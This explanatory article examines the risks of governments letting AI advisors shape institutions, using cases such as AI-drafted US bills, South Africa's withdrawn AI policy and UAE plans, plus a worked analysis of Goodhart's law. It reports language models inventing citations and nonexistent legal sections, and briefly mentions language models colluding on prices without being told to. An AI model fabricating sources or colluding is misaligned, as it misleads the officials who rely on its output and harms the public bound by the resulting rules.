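# Risks of delegating institutional design to AI advisors

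## What does it mean to let an AI advise on the design of institutions?

Institutional design is the deliberate choice of the rules and offices under which people will act together for years, such as how a country picks its judges, how a tax law divides the proceeds, or who answers to whom in a health agency. Legislatures have long taken advice on such choices from lawyers, civil servants and foreign consultants. Some governments and firms now also take it from AI systems, mostly large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. An AI advisor here means a system that recommends a design, which people then formally decide whether to adopt. These systems are appealing because they draft in minutes, cost little, and draw on more legal text than any one lawyer could read. But a bad design may take years to show its faults, and by then it may be very hard to remove.

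An institution, for these purposes, is a lasting set of rules and offices that shapes how people act together. A court, a tax law and a health agency all qualify. A classic definition by an economic historian, North (1991), in *Institutions*, casts the net wider and takes in taboos, customs and codes of conduct alongside constitutions, laws and property rights. No assembly can enact a custom, so design works on the formal rules. But customs settle much of what a formal rule does in practice, which is why McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, separates the rules on paper from the rules people use. (The workshop is the school of institutional analysis that Vincent and Elinor Ostrom founded at Indiana University.)

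Institutions are designed at three levels. Constitutional design settles who may make rules and by what procedure. Legal design produces the rules themselves. Organizational design arranges a particular body's departments, chain of command and budget process. Each level constrains the one below it. *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design* gives the example of the public corporation in the United States. Corporate and tax law prescribe its form, and constitutional law constrains both. Williamson (2000), in *The New Institutional Economics*, adds that organizational arrangements are reconsidered every year to every decade. Major changes in constitutions and basic laws take decades or centuries, unless a war, a collapse or a financial crisis creates a rare opportunity for faster change.

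A hypothetical region of two million people has just gained self-government. Its elected assembly has a small staff and one year to settle three questions, and it asks an AI advisor about each. The constitutional question is how to appoint the judges of the region's constitutional court, which can strike down the assembly's own laws. The legal question is how to share tax revenue among towns, some of which have far more business to tax than others. The organizational question is whether the health agency should have one central office or local boards with their own budgets.

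### How a model comes by its recommendations

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict that text better. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. Given the question about the court, it might well continue with three more exam questions on judicial appointments. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model also reproduces the patterns in its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation.

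Post-training turns a language model into a system that answers prompts. Developers first train the model to recognize instructions and respond to them. They then train it on human approval, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a separate program, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the language model further to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

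Developers have a firmer training signal for some subjects than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for tasks such as mathematics and code, which have right and wrong answers. Nothing comparable exists for the design of a court. A forum post, *Is it time to start training AI in governance and policy-making?*, argues that policy has no equivalent of the compilers and unit tests that programmers use to check their code automatically, and that human feedback is a risky substitute because policy experts disagree so strongly.

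Suppose the advisor recommends that a mixed commission of judges and legislators nominate candidates for the court. That recommendation depends on what people have written about courts, which is plentiful for some countries and sparse for others, and on the kind of answer that raters liked during the model's training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and they presumably also give worse advice about legal traditions recorded mainly in those languages. How courts with mixed commissions have fared affects the recommendation only if somebody wrote it down and the raters, or the reward model that imitates them, happened to favor answers that got it right.

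Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tried to measure how much post-training matters by comparing Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, before and after it. In one test, each version ranked five groups of stakeholders in a company's decision, 50 times in each of eight scenarios. The base model ranked shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After post-training, those shares were 28% and 42%. Another test presented 20 business dilemmas with two options each, one of which was closer to the values that AI companies train for, such as halting food production because contamination was rising, though still legal. The base model leaned toward that option in half of the dilemmas, and the post-trained model did so in 19 of 20. Park then added pressure to choose the other option, such as a looming bankruptcy. The base model switched in 67% of the cases where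 it had initially leaned toward the option closer to those values, and the post-trained model switched in 9% of such cases.

The ranking result is more informative than the dilemma result. In the dilemmas, the base model's choices were close to random (even where it favored the cautious option, it chose it only 58% of the time on average), so some of its switching is probably noise rather than flexibility. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of instruction-following from the rest of post-training, and it concerns companies, not courts. Still, two models with the same architecture and prompt ranked different people first, and an institution that follows such a model's advice adopts its ranking.

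### From looking things up to adopting by habit

Bodies can use the same AI system in very different ways. The table lists five uses, ordered by how much the body delegates to the system, with the constitutional court as the example.

| Use | In the region | What is left for the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up comparisons | The system describes how other small regions appoint constitutional judges | Choosing a design and writing it |
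| Drafting text for a chosen design | The assembly has settled on a mixed commission, and the system writes the article | Choosing the design, checking the text |
| Proposing options | The system lists four ways to appoint judges, with arguments for each | Choosing from the list |
| Recommending one option | The system names one of the four as best | Accepting or refusing |
| Adoption as a matter of course | The assembly passes what the system recommends unless someone finds a special reason not to | Signing |

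Even the modest uses involve some design. A comparison depends on which regions count as comparable. A draft article on a mixed commission has to provide for deadlock, and if the assembly never considered deadlock, the system's draft decides what happens. Whether the assembly routinely adopts the system's advice, however, has nothing to do with the software. The same model, answering the same prompt, can be one of several sources of advice in the assembly's first year and the normal source of legislation in its fifth, without anyone having voted for the change.

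Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, describe a similar but longer continuum for regulators. It begins with the incidental use of an AI system to see whether enforcement priorities have shifted over a decade. It ends with laws that contain an algorithm, such as a pollution limit that a learning program keeps resetting as companies adapt. At that end, the system no longer makes a recommendation that someone could refuse. Cuéllar and Huq point out that people still exercise judgment, but they do so earlier, when they choose the program's goal and data. The people bound by the rule may never see those choices. Something similar is already true of AI advice, because developers make choices in post-training long before the assembly asks its first question.

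### Formal and real authority

The question of who decides on the court combines two things that Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what gets decided. In one of their examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, which may in turn defer to the top executives, who often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

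Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who suggests projects. For present purposes these are the assembly and the AI advisor. Each tries to find out what the candidate projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E, the agent with probability e. A principal who succeeds picks the project that suits the principal best and has no need of the agent. A principal who fails adopts whatever an informed agent suggests, because picking blind would be worse. The agent's favorite therefore goes through with probability (1 − E)e. Write B for the value to the principal of the principal's own best project, and α for the fraction of B that the principal can expect from the agent's favorite. Leaving aside the cost of study, the principal expects to gain

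EB + (1 − E)eαB.

To take invented numbers, suppose the assembly's staff can work out one design question in five (E = 0.2), the advisor has an informed suggestion nine times in ten (e = 0.9), and its suggestions are worth on average 60% of what the assembly would have chosen with full knowledge (α = 0.6). The assembly's own judgment then settles 20% of the questions, the advisor's settles 72%, and nothing happens on the other 8%. The assembly need not be lazy or gullible to accept this, because it expects 0.63B per question, against 0.2B if it acted only on what its staff had worked out.

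The advice also weakens the motive to study. In the model, the marginal benefit of a higher chance of being informed is (1 − αe)B. This is B without an advisor, 0.46B with this one, and less with a better one.

Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority toward the agent, and two of them closely fit institutional design. One is overload, where a principal has formal authority over more matters than there is time to look into. The other is urgency. They observe that company directors and outside members of thesis juries who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to approve it. Constitutional moments tend to be urgent too. Few people can spend a year studying judicial appointments during the crises and breakdowns that open Williamson's windows for reform.

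The theory applies even if the advisor does not want anything. In the original, the agent pursues private benefits, such as a better career, but the argument holds whenever α is below one, whatever the reason. Another part of the theory fits an AI advisor less well. In a firm, subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them put in less effort, so a boss who gives up some control gets more initiative in return. A language model does not put in less effort because the assembly might refuse its advice, so the assembly does not get this benefit from giving up control.

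The result that rubber-stamping benefits the principal also depends on the agent's favorite project never leaving the principal worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption in a footnote. If one of the projects would do harm, the principal approves a proposal only after the agent has disclosed information showing that it is not the harmful one. This works when the information is "hard", meaning that the principal can verify it. In designing a constitutional court, the main worry is the harmful option, and hard information about how a court will behave in thirty years is scarce.

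Park argues that an AI system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the sign-off. On that view, authority can begin to shift when the system proposes options, before it recommends one, so forbidding recommendations would not by itself restore managers' control.

Lawyers have dealt with a version of this problem before, because legislatures create agencies that know more than they do and that may drift from their original purposes. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025), which discusses using AI to govern AI, draws on administrative law for rules on when delegation may occur, what it may cover and which processes keep the delegate to its purpose. The parallel is useful but incomplete, because such rules presuppose a formal act of delegation, and an assembly that merely keeps following an AI's advice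 has not made one.

### How this differs from advice on code or medicine

Programmers and doctors also follow advice they have not fully checked, often with good results. Institutional design is a harder case because there are few trials, results take a long time to appear, people disagree about the goals, and the designs change who will later judge them.

The region will have only one constitutional court, so nobody can test its design repeatedly, as a programmer tests code, or across thousands of cases, as a drug trial does. Courts elsewhere are hard to compare with it because their history, parties and customs all differ at once, and McGinnis holds that nobody can fully understand an institution apart from the others around it. Williamson believed the field had made enormous progress over the quarter century he surveyed, but he began by admitting that "we are still very ignorant about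 institutions", and gave their complexity as a chief cause. A model trained on that literature will have the same gaps in its knowledge.

Flaws in an institution's design can also take years to appear, whereas faulty code often fails within minutes. A rule for appointing judges may look fine until the court first has to decide against a popular government, which could be fifteen years away. By then, the assembly members who took the advice will probably have left, and the developer will have long since replaced the model that gave it.

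People who share a constitution agree less about what it is for than a patient and doctor agree about what recovery is. McGinnis lists efficiency, equity, legitimacy, accountability and adaptability among the standards by which people judge institutions, along with fiscal equivalence, the principle that those who benefit from a public service should help pay for it. In the region's revenue law, equity is a reason to send more money to the poorer towns, and fiscal equivalence is a reason to send less. More data will not settle how much each should count. McGinnis, writing about human analysts, is wary of the word "design" because it suggests that they are in a position to give communities unbiased advice.

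The last feature has no real counterpart in medicine, where a drug does not determine who evaluates it. Constitutional choices determine who may take part in later decisions. If someone challenges the way the region appoints its judges, judges appointed that way may hear the case. A revenue formula makes some towns richer and so better able to defend the formula. A central health office would probably compile the figures on whether centralization had worked. A design can therefore appear successful partly because it selected the people who judge it or the figures they use.

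All four are matters of degree. The harms of some medical treatments also appear only after decades. The health agency is closer to medicine than the court is, because the region could try local boards in two districts, keep a central office for the rest, and compare them after five years. Revenue sharing falls between the two, since the assembly can amend the formula but the towns will have built their budgets on it.

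## Where are governments already using AI to write rules, and what has gone wrong?

No government is publicly known to have let an AI advisor decide anything as large as the design of a constitutional court. In most known cases, officials have already chosen a policy and use AI to draft the text. A few governments have announced plans to go further. The known failures are mostly small and were found quickly, such as citations of laws that do not exist.

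### Bills drafted with chatbots in the US Congress

American legislators began disclosing that they had used AI to draft bills soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) lists three early cases. In 2023 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said he had drafted portions of a federal bill with ChatGPT. The same year Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York Assembly, disclosed that he had used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to rental agreements. In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a state representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT for part of a bill on political deepfakes.

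By 2026 such use had become routine. A Republican congressional aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot. His subcommittee had also used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. A committee delegates more when it uses AI to suggest witnesses than when it uses AI to draft an amendment, because it learns about its options from witnesses.

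Much of the resulting text ends up at the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' proposals into statutory language. In August 2026 Politico, drawing on eight current and former officials, reported that AI-drafted bills full of mistakes were swamping the office. Many other outlets then ran the story, but they all relied on Politico's report and add no independent evidence.

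Some mistakes are harder to spot than others. Some drafts cite sections of the US Code that do not exist, according to NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals*. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (2026) reports that others define "state" as only the fifty states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from federal programs. The subtlest example comes from Wade Ballou, who headed the office from 2016 to 2024 and thinks AI will miss whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.

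Ballou's example is partly a question of design. A $1,000 credit takes $1,000 off a family's tax bill, while a $1,000 deduction takes $1,000 off its taxable income. The deduction saves $220 for a family taxed at 22% and nothing for a family too poor to owe tax. A grant can reach both families equally. If a sponsor wants to help the poor, a bill that uses a deduction will miss families who owe no tax, even if it is grammatical and cites the right sections.

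The most repeated claim in the story is that the office spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would take to write them from scratch. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, attributes this claim to one unnamed person who has advised the office on the technology, and it is an impression rather than a measurement. It is plausible, because a lawyer repairing a chatbot's draft has to find out whether the sponsor wanted each clause, whereas one writing from scratch already knows what each clause is for. But offices whose AI drafts needed little repair had less reason to talk to a reporter.

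The House Office of the Legislative Counsel was overloaded regardless of AI. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025), Burke told a House subcommittee that his office had prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, nearly three times the number that members introduced, as well as 21,484 amendments. In the first 60 days of the next Congress, requests for legislation rose to 5,623, from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* presents this 72% increase alongside complaints about AI. Burke did not attribute the increase to AI, and the number of bills introduced was already rising. House members introduced 6,536 in 2015–16 and 9,709 in 2021–22, nearly all of them before ChatGPT existed, and 10,564 in 2023–24.

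The office seems, from Burke's staffing figures, to have more people to catch errors, but they are less experienced on average. It had 47 attorneys in 2018 and 73 in April 2025, while their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. When Burke testified in March 2026, Stan reports, the office had 78 attorneys, and 58% of them had served for less than ten years, up from 40% in 2018. The experts in each field also spend time training new lawyers, in addition to drafting.

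To save its lawyers' time, the office has set up a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and do not want legal review. Burke did not connect this track with AI, but it could allow a chatbot's draft to be introduced as a bill without any of the office's lawyers checking whether it makes legal sense.

### What staff no longer have to work out

Politico's sources also worried about how these tools affect the people who use them. According to Engadget, staff who draft with AI do not have to learn an issue as deeply as before. NV adds that people who introduce such drafts often struggle to say what they want the policy to achieve. A year earlier, Burke had told the subcommittee that his office teaches congressional staff mainly by drafting with them, and that its workload left too little time to do this.

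TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how House tax bills used to be drafted. Ward Hussey, their principal drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned the committee's staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the statute. A sponsor who had not considered the difference between a credit and a deduction would presumably have had to do so at that stage. A chatbot can write a bill without raising the question, in which case the sponsor gets whichever one the chatbot put in the draft.

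The same TaxProf Blog post gives good reason not to blame AI for all of this. The House tax committee began to demand full legislative text before its deliberations in the mid-1990s, so text could already come before policy. Committee staff numbers fell after 1994, and the share of partisan staff in the process had been growing since 1990. The post also suggests that staff might recover some of the lost expertise if they use AI to go back and forth between policy and text, instead of as the only step between an idea and a bill.

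### Narrower tools, and how little anyone discloses

Specialized tools can avoid some of the chatbots' mistakes. House staff can use the Comparative Print Suite to see how a proposal would change existing law. Engadget reports that the suite returns an error when it cannot determine where a change belongs, whereas a chatbot may make something up. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, released a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with a tool called the Byrd Bot. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) explains that the tool generates text that complies with the Byrd Rule, a Senate restriction on what certain budget bills may contain.

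In both cases, somebody can check the output against current law or the Senate's Byrd Rule. That is useful for drafting, but a budget plan can comply fully with the Byrd Rule and still be bad.

AI has struggled even to summarize bills, a more modest task than writing them. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, found that fewer than 3% of 3,000 AI-generated bill summaries met its accuracy standards, according to Legis1. The service's director, Karen Donfried, warned a House committee in June 2026 that AI could not yet replace human expertise in analyzing bills.

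None of these errors is known to have become law. According to NV, there is no confirmed case of the House or Senate voting on a bill written entirely by AI, but partial use is hard to establish from outside. In June 2026, Gizmodo reported that Representative Anna Paulina Luna had posted material suggesting that a staffer had drafted legislation with Anthropic's Claude. In another post, Luna seemed to confirm that the chatbot had at least edited a bill, but she deleted that post and replaced it with one saying that Claude had only written a summary. Drafting, editing and summarizing a bill are different degrees of delegation on the scale from looking things up to adopting by habit, and the public had only Luna's statements to indicate which had occurred.

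Executive agencies can also write binding rules without a vote in Congress. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Fewer people could reject such a draft than could reject a bill, though the public can normally comment on a proposed regulation and courts can strike down a final one. The report described a plan, so it offers no evidence about how such regulations work in practice.

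### The policy South Africa withdrew

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it sixteen days later. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources, apparently invented by a language model. He said the fictitious sources had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. The government suspended four officials during an internal investigation.

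It is unclear how much of the work officials had delegated. Someone may have asked a model for a bibliography at the last minute, or a model may have written much of the text. The difference matters because the draft proposed seven new institutions, including a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulatory authority, an ombudsperson's office and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI when nobody is clearly liable.

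The draft had already passed a socio-economic impact assessment, senior officials across government had agreed to it, and the Cabinet had approved it for publication. Perhaps nobody involved thought it was their job to check references. But someone at those stages should have asked what evidence supported creating seven new bodies, and a reviewer who tried to read the cited evidence would have found that some of it did not exist.

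Legal and policy commentators also objected that the policy did not clearly assign regulatory responsibilities and gave too little detail on funding and coordination between sectors. If they were right, those flaws could have caused trouble for as long as the new bodies existed. But the minister withdrew the draft because of the false references. One critic of the episode still thought the insurance fund was worth rescuing, which is reasonable, since a false citation removes support for a proposal but is not evidence that the proposal is bad.

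### What the United Arab Emirates plans

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious public plan. In November 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, a minister of state and secretary general of the Cabinet, described a "legislative intelligence" system that the government hopes to make available in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists. According to Al Bayan's report of her speech, *مريم الحمادي* (2026), the system is meant to connect laws with court rulings, government services and public opinion, and to follow developments abroad. It would find gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. Once a law is in force, it would monitor enforcement and assess the law's effects in real time. The government expects the system to shorten the process of issuing legislation by up to 70%.

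This is nominally the third of the five uses described earlier, proposing options, but finding gaps may matter more. Whether the absence of a law is a gap depends on what one thinks the law should cover. A ministry that works through the system's list of gaps lets the system set much of its agenda, even if specialists then revise every draft.

The 70% target could reduce the time specialists have to do their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law now takes ten months, five for research and drafting and five for consultation, review and approval. Software that did all the research and drafting overnight would shorten the process by 50%. To reach 70%, the government would have to cut consultation, review and approval from five months to three. Speed is also much easier to measure than the quality of a law, and a target for it adds to the urgency that, on Aghion and Tirole's account,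 shifts real authority to whoever supplies the proposals.

The plan to assess laws in real time could help, because it might reveal some flaws sooner. But the same system would propose a law and then help evaluate it, so a group left out of the draft could also be left out of the measurements.

Al Hammadi presented other goals besides speed. She said the government should judge laws by their effect on people's quality of life. If an AI agent issues trade licenses, for example, she said applicants must get fair treatment, know who is responsible and be able to contest a wrong or biased decision. She also described the country's existing "legislation lab," which allows trials of new technologies that current law obstructs or does not cover. Driverless vehicles went through such trials before operating commercially, and the Cabinet is now preparing a decision to regulate them. Running trials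 first is better than drafting from theory, at least for rules that a government can try out on a small scale.

The legislative system is part of a wider program in which the government aims to move half of its work to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, within two years. In September 2026 the government launched an AI adviser to the Cabinet, meant to make decisions faster and more accurate (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). How much ministers delegate to it depends on whether they use it to look up background figures or to recommend which of two laws to adopt. In December the government also issued a decree-law on federal entities' use of AI (Emirates 24|7, *UAE issues federal decree-law regulating use of AI in government entities*, 2026). The legislative system is still in development, so nobody can yet say whether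 its drafts are good or how often the specialists will reject them.

### A president who cited Gemini and a minister in name

In October 2026 President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea cited an answer from Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies should be allowed to attend Cabinet meetings. Who attends the Cabinet is a question of institutional design, though a small one. NPR reports a public backlash, in which opposition politicians argued that AI-generated answers should not guide government decisions.

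As NPR describes it, Lee used the AI's answer to support a position he already held, which would put the case near the bottom of the scale. The opposition's complaint was based on the assumption that the answer had guided his decision. Citing the answer still matters because a leader who says "the AI agrees with me" gains credibility from the AI's apparent neutrality, although the answer may have depended on how someone worded the question. Lee at least cited it publicly, so his opponents could object. Similar unease about machines in lawmaking motivated a proposed constitutional amendment in California.

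Albania's AI minister, Diella, has had far more publicity than its functions warrant, at least as a case of AI rule-making. Albania's information agency introduced Diella in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's online portal. Diella used OpenAI models supplied by Microsoft to direct citizens to the right service and help them obtain documents, which the portal's existing software produced. In September 2025 it received the title of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. The president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and operating it, so formal authority remained with a person.

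Rama said Diella would make public tenders "100% free of corruption," and the government planned to transfer procurement work to the system gradually. Judging bids means applying rules that someone else has written, and none of Diella's known functions involves drafting laws or recommending institutions. When Rama played a video of Diella addressing parliament, opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the customary debate on the government's program. Rama later announced 83 more AI assistants for members of parliament. If members consult them on bills, these assistants could come closer to lawmaking than Diella does.

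### Errors that show up at once and errors that take years

Nearly all the failures described so far are visible drafting errors, which someone can find by comparing the text with something that already exists, such as the US Code, a library catalog or the sponsor's stated intention. In a design error, the text expresses what its sponsors wanted, but the resulting institution still works badly. The table compares errors from the cases above with two that the hypothetical region from the previous section might make.

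| Error | What would reveal it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A cited study or section of law does not exist | Looking it up | Within minutes |
| "State" leaves out the District of Columbia | A drafter who knows whom the program should reach | At review, if there is one |
| A deduction stands where the sponsor wanted a credit | Asking the sponsor whom the money should help | At review, or after the first tax returns |
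| The commission that nominates judges can deadlock | A dispute bitter enough to cause a deadlock | Perhaps after ten years |
| Local health boards hide their own failures | An outside audit, if anyone orders one | Possibly never |

Everything known to have gone wrong in Congress and South Africa belongs in the first three rows. This is weak evidence about the last two, because AI-drafted bills became common too recently for any resulting institution to have had time to fail, and hardly any of the cases involve a government building an institution that an AI system had recommended. No one appears to keep a systematic record of which provisions came from a model, so if an agency created in 2027 fails in 2040, investigators may be unable to tell whether a chatbot, a lobbyist or a staff member introduced the flaw.

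Visible errors are also the easiest for developers to remove. A program can check every citation against the US Code before a lawyer sees the draft. That would save the lawyers a lot of work but also remove a warning sign. The invented references in Pretoria made people doubt the whole document. A draft with the same seven bodies and correct references would have attracted less suspicion, though its provisions would have been no better.

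The record is also biased toward failures, because uneventful use doesn't get reported. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor's entry on the congressional bills, OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers* (2026), has a summary labeled as AI-generated. An aide who used Copilot to draft a correct amendment would have no incident to report. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these anecdotes without knowing how many bills AI helped to draft.

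Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* examined ordinary use through the Congressional Record and the text of bills. It found that members and their staff had adopted AI widely, with no effect on policy outcomes. AI did not change the bills they proposed or make them more productive. It did affect their speeches, making those written with AI more socially progressive than the speaker's own ideology would predict. The findings on bills count against the idea that chatbots have already changed what Congress tries to do. They are less informative about the bills' quality, since a bill can propose the same policies as earlier bills and still define "state" incorrectly.

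## What happens when an AI optimizes a measurable stand-in for a good institution?

An AI system searching for a good institutional design needs a way to rank the candidates. Nobody can measure the quality of a court or a health agency directly, so the system ranks designs by a proxy metric, a measurable quantity such as average waiting time that stands in for what people care about. The system may then find a design that scores very well but works badly. This risk depends on how the proxy relates to its target and on how hard the system searches.

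### Choosing rules for people who know more than the designer

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) uses the field's nickname, "inverse game theory". Game theory works in the other direction, taking the rules as given and predicting how people will act.

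The main difficulty is that people may gain by hiding what they know from the designer. Suppose the hypothetical region wants to license one company to run its only ferry, and wants to choose the company that values the license most. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) compares three sealed-bid rules for such a sale. If the highest bidder pays a price fixed in advance, companies will exaggerate how much they value the license. If the highest bidder pays its own bid, they will bid less than the license is worth to them. If the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, they can do no better than bid what it is worth to them. For example, a company that values the license at 80 and faces a top rival bid of 70 gains 10 by bidding 80. Bidding 75 would win at the same price, and bidding 65 would forfeit the gain. If the top rival bid is 90, the company can win only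 by paying more than the license is worth to it.

Economists call a rule incentive compatible when each participant does best by reporting truthfully. According to the revelation principle, if a set of rules produces an outcome when everyone responds as well as possible to everyone else, some incentive-compatible rule that asks people for their information can produce the same outcome. Suppose two companies bid for the ferry under the rule that winners pay their own bid, and each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each then does best to bid half its own value. The region can get the same result by asking both for their true values and charging the winner half of what it reported. This rule makes the reduction each company would have made itself, so neither gains by lying. A designer can therefore search only truthful rules, a much smaller set than all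 conceivable rules.

The principle assumes that the designer will stick to the rule after hearing the answers, which is doubtful for a legislature. Towns that reveal their full tax base may reasonably fear that next year's assembly will rewrite the revenue formula. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this problem, known as limited commitment, among those that theorists have taken up since 2006.

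### What "optimal" depends on

A mechanism is optimal only for the objective and the beliefs that the designer fed in. Suppose just one company wants the ferry license, and the region names a take-it-or-leave-it price. If the region thinks the company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a price p sells with probability 1 − p/100, and expected revenue is

p(1 − p/100).

Average revenue is highest at a price of 50, where it is 25, but there is a 50% chance that the company refuses that price and no ferry runs. If the region had asked for the price most likely to get it a ferry, the answer would have been zero. And if the company's value is really between 0 and 40, it will always refuse a price of 50.

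Robert Wilson, a Stanford economist who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on auctions, argued in the 1980s that the theory should rely less and less on such assumptions. He thought a good mechanism shouldn't depend on fine details of what participants know or believe about each other. The rule that charges half the reported value fails this test, because once a third company joins, each company does best to overstate its value by a third. The second-price rule passes, because truthful bidding is best whatever the others believe or do.

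Theorists have nothing as precise for a constitutional court. Tacchetti and colleagues note that even the sale of two items to two bidders is only partly solved, and voting rules are limited by impossibility theorems. An AI advisor asked about a court has to rely on a rough simulation or its own predictions, and perhaps nobody will ever write down the objective and beliefs behind its answer.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

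The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them. Suppose the region's assembly judges designs for its health agency by average waiting time.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the target correlate imperfectly. The districts with the shortest waits will include some that were lucky, perhaps because they had no flu outbreak. If the assembly copies the organization of the best-scoring district, it should expect a less impressive result.

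Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves outside the range in which the measure correlated with the goal. Among clinics with waits of two to ten weeks, shorter waits may well correlate with better care. Eliminating waits entirely might require three-minute appointments, and data from ordinary clinics would not show the harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it involves a sharp change in behavior.

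In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the target are correlated, but neither causes the other. For example, well-staffed clinics have both short waits and careful doctors. A new booking system could shorten the waits without adding staff. Patients would then get the same care sooner, which is worth something, but anyone relying on the correlation would have expected the care itself to improve too.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people who know the metric manipulate it. A district manager could keep patients off the official list until an appointment is near, so that the recorded wait starts late. Manipulation may not require a decision to cheat. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes language models that set prices for competing sellers above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Districts that let AI agents manage their lists could likewise game a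 target without anyone deciding to.

### Picking the best of ten thousand

The regressional form is the easiest to quantify. Suppose each candidate design has a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The advisor estimates each value with an independent error drawn from the same distribution, then recommends the design with the highest estimate.

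The estimates have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 estimates averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the highest estimate, which gives the recommended design an average true value of about 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, the highest estimate averages about 5.4 and the true value about 2.7.

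The assembly therefore gets 1.8 less than the advisor estimated in the first case and 2.7 less in the second, even though the advisor's estimate of any design picked in advance would have been right on average. The longer search is still worthwhile because it raises the true value by about half, but it also increases the shortfall by the same proportion.

*Embedded Agency* suggests Bayes' rule as the remedy for regressional Goodhart, which here means halving every estimate. That corrects the assembly's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change if some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, a familiar design might have an estimate of 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and a novel design an estimate of 5 with an error standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the first estimate by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, giving expected true values of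 1.6 and 1.0, so the familiar design is the better choice despite its lower estimate.

All of this assumes normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, a measure equal to the goal plus an error, with other distributions. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top scores. A good score is still evidence of a good design in this case, but an extremely high score is evidence of a very large error in the measure.

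The effect is similar if only one design in 100 has an error with a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because a bug in the advisor's simulation affects only unusual designs. About 100 of the 10,000 candidates have such errors, and the highest estimate averages about 25, nearly all of it error. The recommended design has an average true value of about 0.25, hardly better than one picked at random. If the advisor had considered only 100 candidates, that average would have been about 1.3, so the longer search produces a worse institution on average.

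Nobody has measured which of these cases is closer to real institutional advice. Heavy tails seem plausible, because a simulation that models a design incorrectly can be off by almost any amount, and there are few past examples to correct it against.

### Two rules designed by machines

Researchers let machines search for economic rules before chatbots became common. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated economy in which workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. A separate program, the planner, sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the workers share the revenue equally. The workers learn by trial and error to improve their own well-being, while the planner learns to improve a measure of social welfare.

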